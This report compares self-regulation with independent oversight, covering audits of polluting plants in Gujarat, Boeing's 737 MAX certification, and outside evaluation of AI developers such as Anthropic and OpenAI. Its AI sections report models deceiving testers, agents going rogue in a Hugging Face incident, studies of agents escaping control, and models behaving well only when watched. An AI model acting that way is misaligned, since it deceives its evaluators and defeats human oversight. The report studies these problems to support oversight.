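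- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

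Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants audited under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit for most plants. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

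| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The re-checks did not cluster just under the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently some auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

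Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the change seems to have come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

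The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

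### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, re-checks or accuracy bonuses. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began in the second year, which hints that they had an effect. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so another change at that time could explain the jump.

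The researchers also think the parts work only together. If auditors earned more but nobody re-checked their readings, they could take the extra money and keep inventing figures. If the colleges re-checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. A government that copied only the central pool might therefore benefit much less than Gujarat did.

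By a rough estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. But the reform lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with auditors. Results may also differ where a few large audit firms have reputations to protect.

The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so the experiment did not directly test voluntary self-regulation. But the same conflict of interest can arise in a voluntary scheme, such as Responsible Care's certification, when a company hires the auditor who certifies it.

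### Inspections and threats

Even an honest assessment helps only if the company acts on it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when those that promised to police themselves followed through. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

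The finding about threats may be less of a problem than it looks for people who want the law to back voluntary commitments. Managers who adopt a programme just after a regulator has threatened them may mostly want to placate the regulator, while those who adopt one unprompted are more likely to mean it. A threat could therefore bring in less sincere members and still make them behave better than they otherwise would have. Because regulators don't choose at random whom to inspect or threaten, this evidence of cause and effect is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

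Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Their results also suggest that rewarding companies with fewer inspections for promising to police themselves is risky, because inspections help make those promises credible. The Environmental Protection Agency appears to have offered this reward to members of its 33/50 programme. The companies with the worst records, which regulators would most like to reform, also seem the least suited to self-policing.

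### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new American airliner before it can carry passengers. The law lets the agency appoint manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees, called authorised representatives, acted for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans covering new flight software called MCAS.

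Boeing added the MCAS software because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single external sensor. On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board.

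### What the FAA did not learn

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several warnings that never reached the regulator. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four Boeing authorised representatives who knew about the test told the FAA.

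In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes of their meeting included a warning that calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing didn't resolve these concerns, and the committee says the representative didn't tell the FAA about the 2016 ones.

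In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

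In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Yet the committee acknowledges that not every failure to pass on information broke the rules, and that Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and some of its language is harsh, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, a less partisan source, supports its main points. In 2021, the office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough.

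It is less clear whether delegation reduced the FAA's own capacity. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says it did, and 43 per cent of the FAA employees who answered a later survey thought the agency delegated too much. The watchdog found that engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance certification with oversight. This evidence does not establish whether delegation caused the FAA's shortage of engineers or resulted from it.

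Some failures had little to do with staff numbers. FAA offices shared information poorly, and managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. According to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation, Boeing also inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests after the crashes. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure and were part of the work to return the plane to service.

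### How the law changed

The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. It requires makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system might fail. The FAA must check the maker's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems. It must also approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to represent the agency, and the law prohibits supervisors from interfering with those employees' work.

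These rules directly address what went wrong with MCAS. They entitle the FAA to information that Boeing could previously withhold, and they return an important part of the assessment to the regulator. But Congress did not end delegation, and the manufacturer still pays the representatives.

The watchdog made 14 recommendations, and its summary lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft designs, the process that put MCAS on a plane first certified in 1967. The act also dealt mainly with design, but Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* describes another audit, which found weaknesses in the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems with the 737 and 787.

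### Whether regulators could do the work themselves

Defenders of delegation reply that no regulator could do all this work itself. Gujarat's board is responsible for about 20,000 plants. The FAA would need a second set of engineers as skilled as Boeing's to repeat every test of a new airliner, and might have to hire many of them from Boeing.

The aviation system also had a good record. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018, when manufacturers' employees did much of the checking. This is some evidence that delegation can be safe, but better equipment and pilot training probably explain much of the improvement. The MAX crashes also happened to foreign airlines abroad, so American death figures could miss a design fault like the MAX's even if they covered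 later years.

The defenders are still right about the workload. A regulator has to choose which work to keep for itself, and Gujarat's re-checks suggest that a small amount is sometimes enough. Suppose an auditor files 50 readings in a year and 15 of them are false. If the regulator re-checks 10 at random, it has about a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one false reading. One mismatch would prove little, because pollution varies from day to day, but the regulator would pick three false readings a year on average, and a pattern would emerge over several years.

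Random checks work less well for an airliner, because a single wrong assumption among thousands of documents can cause a crash. If the FAA had examined a random fifth of Boeing's documents, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of missing any particular one, such as an analysis of the MCAS sensor. Examining the most dangerous systems closely would work better, and the watchdog criticised the FAA for not yet having such a risk-based approach to overseeing Boeing's representatives. But that approach also depends on the company being candid about which systems are new and what they can do. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, which made the FAA less likely to single it out.

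### When self-evaluation helps and when it harms

The cases suggest six conditions under which self-evaluation supports independent oversight. When they are missing, it can do harm.

| Condition | Case where it helped | Case where its absence did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company decides what it must assess | Congress required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals | Boeing presented MCAS as part of an existing system |
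| The assessor does not need to please the company | Gujarat's assigned auditors filed far fewer false reports | Auditors whom plants had hired reported dirty plants as clean |
| The regulator can get what the company knows | The 2020 act gives the FAA this right, though its effect is not yet clear | Boeing's simulator result did not reach the FAA |
| Bad results become public | Researchers used the Toxics Release Inventory to test Responsible Care | Nearly a third of companies with 2020 climate targets stopped reporting on them |
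| The regulator keeps watching | Closely inspected facilities were likelier to keep their promises | The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS |
| Bad results have consequences | Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution | Gujarat's plants just over the limit hardly changed |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Only the Gujarat evidence comes from a randomised experiment, which tested several changes to auditors' incentives together. The Boeing 737 MAX is a single case that investigators examined because it ended in disaster, so it can show how delegation can fail but not how often it does.

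A regulator may not need all six conditions. An inspectorate that can test any product has less reason to worry about who pays the company's auditor. Publication matters more when the regulator is weak, because it lets researchers and campaigners do some of the checking. But self-evaluation seems unlikely to support oversight if the regulator can neither obtain the company's data nor collect its own.

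A duty to disclose can also backfire if the company still decides what to test, because heavy penalties for what it reports may lead it to test less thoroughly. Boeing would have had no 10-second result to withhold if it had never put a pilot in the simulator. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring the test as well as the result, and by punishing concealment more severely than the fault itself. But with a new technology, the company may be the only one that knows which tests are worth requiring.

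## How independent the evaluation of AI companies is

AI developers usually know best which tests of their models are worth running, as Boeing did with its aircraft. Outsiders also test frontier models, but mostly at the developer's invitation. In Britain and the United States, every outside evaluator seems to depend on developers for at least one of the four things independence requires: appointment, pay, access and the right to publish.

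### Who tests frontier models

Developers' own staff do most of the testing. They can study a model during training and see data that no outsider sees, but they answer to the executives who want to release it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free access to models. Donors fund the rest of its work. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 that had deceived Apollo's testers too often. Anthropic released a later version after more training, a decision it made alone.

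Commercial firms are also starting to evaluate AI companies. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. The two companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

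Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't need the companies' money, but they rely on voluntary agreements to see models before release.

| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | The company | The company | Potentially everything | What the company approves | Only if company leaders agree |
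| Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research | The company invites them | Mostly donors, and companies in some cases | What each agreement allows | Their findings, often after the company has removed secrets | No |
| Commercial firms such as Accenture | The company | Usually the company | What the contract allows, sometimes as much as an employee | What the contract allows | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | Public models, and unreleased ones if the developer agrees | General research, but often only part of its results on a particular model | No |
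| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | Taxpayers | Public models, and unreleased ones if the developer agrees | Since June 2026 the White House has told it not to publish reports on models | No, though other officials have used export controls |

The government, not a company, stopped publication in the American centre's case. The centre is therefore no more dependent on developers than before, but the public learns as little as it would if a company had stopped publication.

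Because companies control access, they also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine Astra before its release but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, attributed this to the companies having "all the bargaining power".

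An evaluator that takes no fees from AI companies can still have reasons to want their goodwill. METR has disclosed that its free access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work and most people with the right skills have worked with the developers or alongside their staff. METR's disclosures at least let readers take these ties into account.

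### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The fullest outside review of an AI company so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on this question. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and staff numbers, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

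METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

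METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, which makes the finding a little more credible.

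Staff also told METR in interviews and surveys that AI helped them a great deal. Such reports are weak evidence on their own. In an experiment METR ran with early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

### What METR said about Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had read public and private versions of the risk report, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted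 in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the same section of the company's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

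### What Anthropic redacted

In return for access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

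Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show rivals how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but because they apply to the same information, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its business. As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish also helps decide whether the company's own risk assessments are adequate.

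The missing evidence matters most for judging whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which can be met if AI doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. At that share, if the pace has doubled, AI has raised it by 80 per cent, just short of doubling it. If the true speed-up is threefold, AI has raised the pace by 160 per cent, and if it is 1.3-fold, by only 24 per cent. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and a reader would need the redacted material to dispute this.

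METR's review corrected Anthropic's self-assessment. Without the review, the public would have had only Anthropic's August account. Anthropic also let METR publish the criticism. McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, and nothing in the published text contradicts this.

It is less clear that Anthropic would allow the same for every finding. METR's conclusion alarmed people who worry about AI, but investors might have liked it because it suggested that Anthropic's products were improving fast. The company was planning to sell its shares to the public later that month. A better test would be a finding that drove customers away, such as a serious fault in a model Anthropic was about to sell. Anthropic also invited METR, decided which data to share and could have refused a second review.

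Evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape control. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The November report was about speeding up AI research, and almost any detail on that subject could help rivals. A public body could read such a report in full under a duty of confidentiality. Thezvi suggested that Congress use its subpoena power to do so.

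### Six days at OpenAI

METR had less time with OpenAI. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, it let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, examine its records. METR takes no payment for such work. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days from 29 July and asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study only one week of the two-month incident and could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

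OpenAI shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so the researchers used AI to help analyse them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that this AI was often "very credulous" about the reasoning it was supposed to examine. Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that they learned some of the main points only on the last day.

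METR still produced a 91-page report, the most comprehensive account of the incident up to then. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months in less depth. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the outside investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI supported the publication of METR's report and said it would use the experience to better support later investigations.

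METR has asked for much more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, to run the models involved and to analyse the data that developers used to train them. If a company can decline such a request, it can choose which of its failures outsiders are able to understand.

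### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who know where the important records are and what they mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason for his dismissal was "the way I communicated with METR", and did not say what was wrong with it. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

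Balesni denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and wrote that the company had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with outside evaluators.

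OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI believed the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

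Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI keeps the details of individual employment cases private. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing the confidentiality that makes companies willing to admit evaluators, but if the researchers are right, it punished people for helping one. Either way, employees who don't know exactly what the three were dismissed for may decide that it is safer to tell evaluators less. METR published another study of OpenAI's systems on 22 October, which suggests there was no complete break between them, though the work may have started before the dismissals.

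Clear rules would reduce this problem. A company and its evaluator could agree in writing which employees may discuss which subjects, and the company could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it may not cover those who speak to a private evaluator such as METR.

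### What an auditor can conclude

An outside "audit" of an AI model can mean a week spent asking it questions or a year spent inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level.

- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This matches the best of current practice.
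- At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and can judge risks across the company.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted when examining the company's systems and decisions.
- At level 4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important.

Suppose a developer says it removed instructions for making pathogens from a model's training data. A level 1 auditor might question the model to see whether it can produce them. At level 2, the auditor could also read the records of how staff filtered the data and interview those staff. The auditor could rule out a second set of company records only at level 4.

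Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers to start at level 1, and those with the most advanced models to aim for level 2 soon. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want companies and governments to pay for research and trials. METR's work with Anthropic had some features of level 2, such as interviews and extensive private data, but it covered one subject and relied on figures that Anthropic supplied.

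The paper's contributors also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, because an audit can be out of date within days. This would make certificates harder for companies to advertise but more accurate. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit from more demand for audits, though their scheme makes it harder for evaluators to exaggerate what a brief test can show.

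### What independence does not cure

Even an evaluator that needed nothing from the company could reach the wrong answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is very difficult to know whether results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can affect the result.

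Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a tester who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Customers who give it a million tasks a day would see about 100 failures a day. More time and computing power would help testers find these faults, so SecureBio's lost day matters regardless of who paid for the work.

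Independent evaluations would help much less if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when observed could pass any number of tests, whether the company or the state pays the evaluator. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

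Evaluations can still rule some things out. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal of their own. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, said test results remain among the industry's best evidence on safety. But an independent evaluator may give people more confidence than the tests justify, particularly if it reports that a model passed without saying which dangers it could not test for.

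### Who could pay and appoint the auditors

If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, neither the White House accord nor Illinois's audit law changes the commercial relationship between them. The main alternatives would change different parts of that relationship.

| Arrangement | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays its auditor | Auditing could grow without relying on donors | An auditor may soften its findings to keep a client |
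| Companies pay into a common fund | No auditor's fee would come directly from the company it assesses | A company that still chooses its auditor could choose a lenient one |
| A public body assigns auditors | Companies could not shop for a favourable auditor | There may be too few qualified auditors without ties to the company |
| A public body licenses auditors | It could remove careless or dishonest ones | Companies could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor |
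| A public body licenses models | A company would need approval before release | Officials could approve a model on the basis of poor tests |

Who pays an evaluator seems to matter less than who chooses it. American drug makers pay fees that cover much of the cost of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but they can't choose the reviewers. An AI company could likewise pay for an auditor chosen by someone else. Paying auditors from a common fund might do little by itself, since the Gujarat experiment tested central payment only together with random assignment and other changes.

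Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI, because only a few organisations may be able to assess a given danger, and one of them may have just finished advising the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Long waiting periods would make auditors more independent, but would also exclude some of the people who best understand the newest models.

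They also propose an "auditor of auditors", based on the body that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. That body inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and a levy on companies and brokers pays for most of its work. Each company still hires its own auditor, so the inspections don't remove the auditor's conflict of interest. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

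None of the payment schemes gives an auditor the right to enter a company or publish its audit findings. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The law could also require companies to give the full report to a public authority and a shorter version to everyone else. Companies could then protect trade secrets without being the only judges of what counts as one.

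Licensing AI models would go furthest, because no other arrangement here would stop a company from releasing a model after a bad evaluation result. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power by letting it evaluate general-purpose models itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw one. Officials with such a power need auditors they can trust, but they also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.
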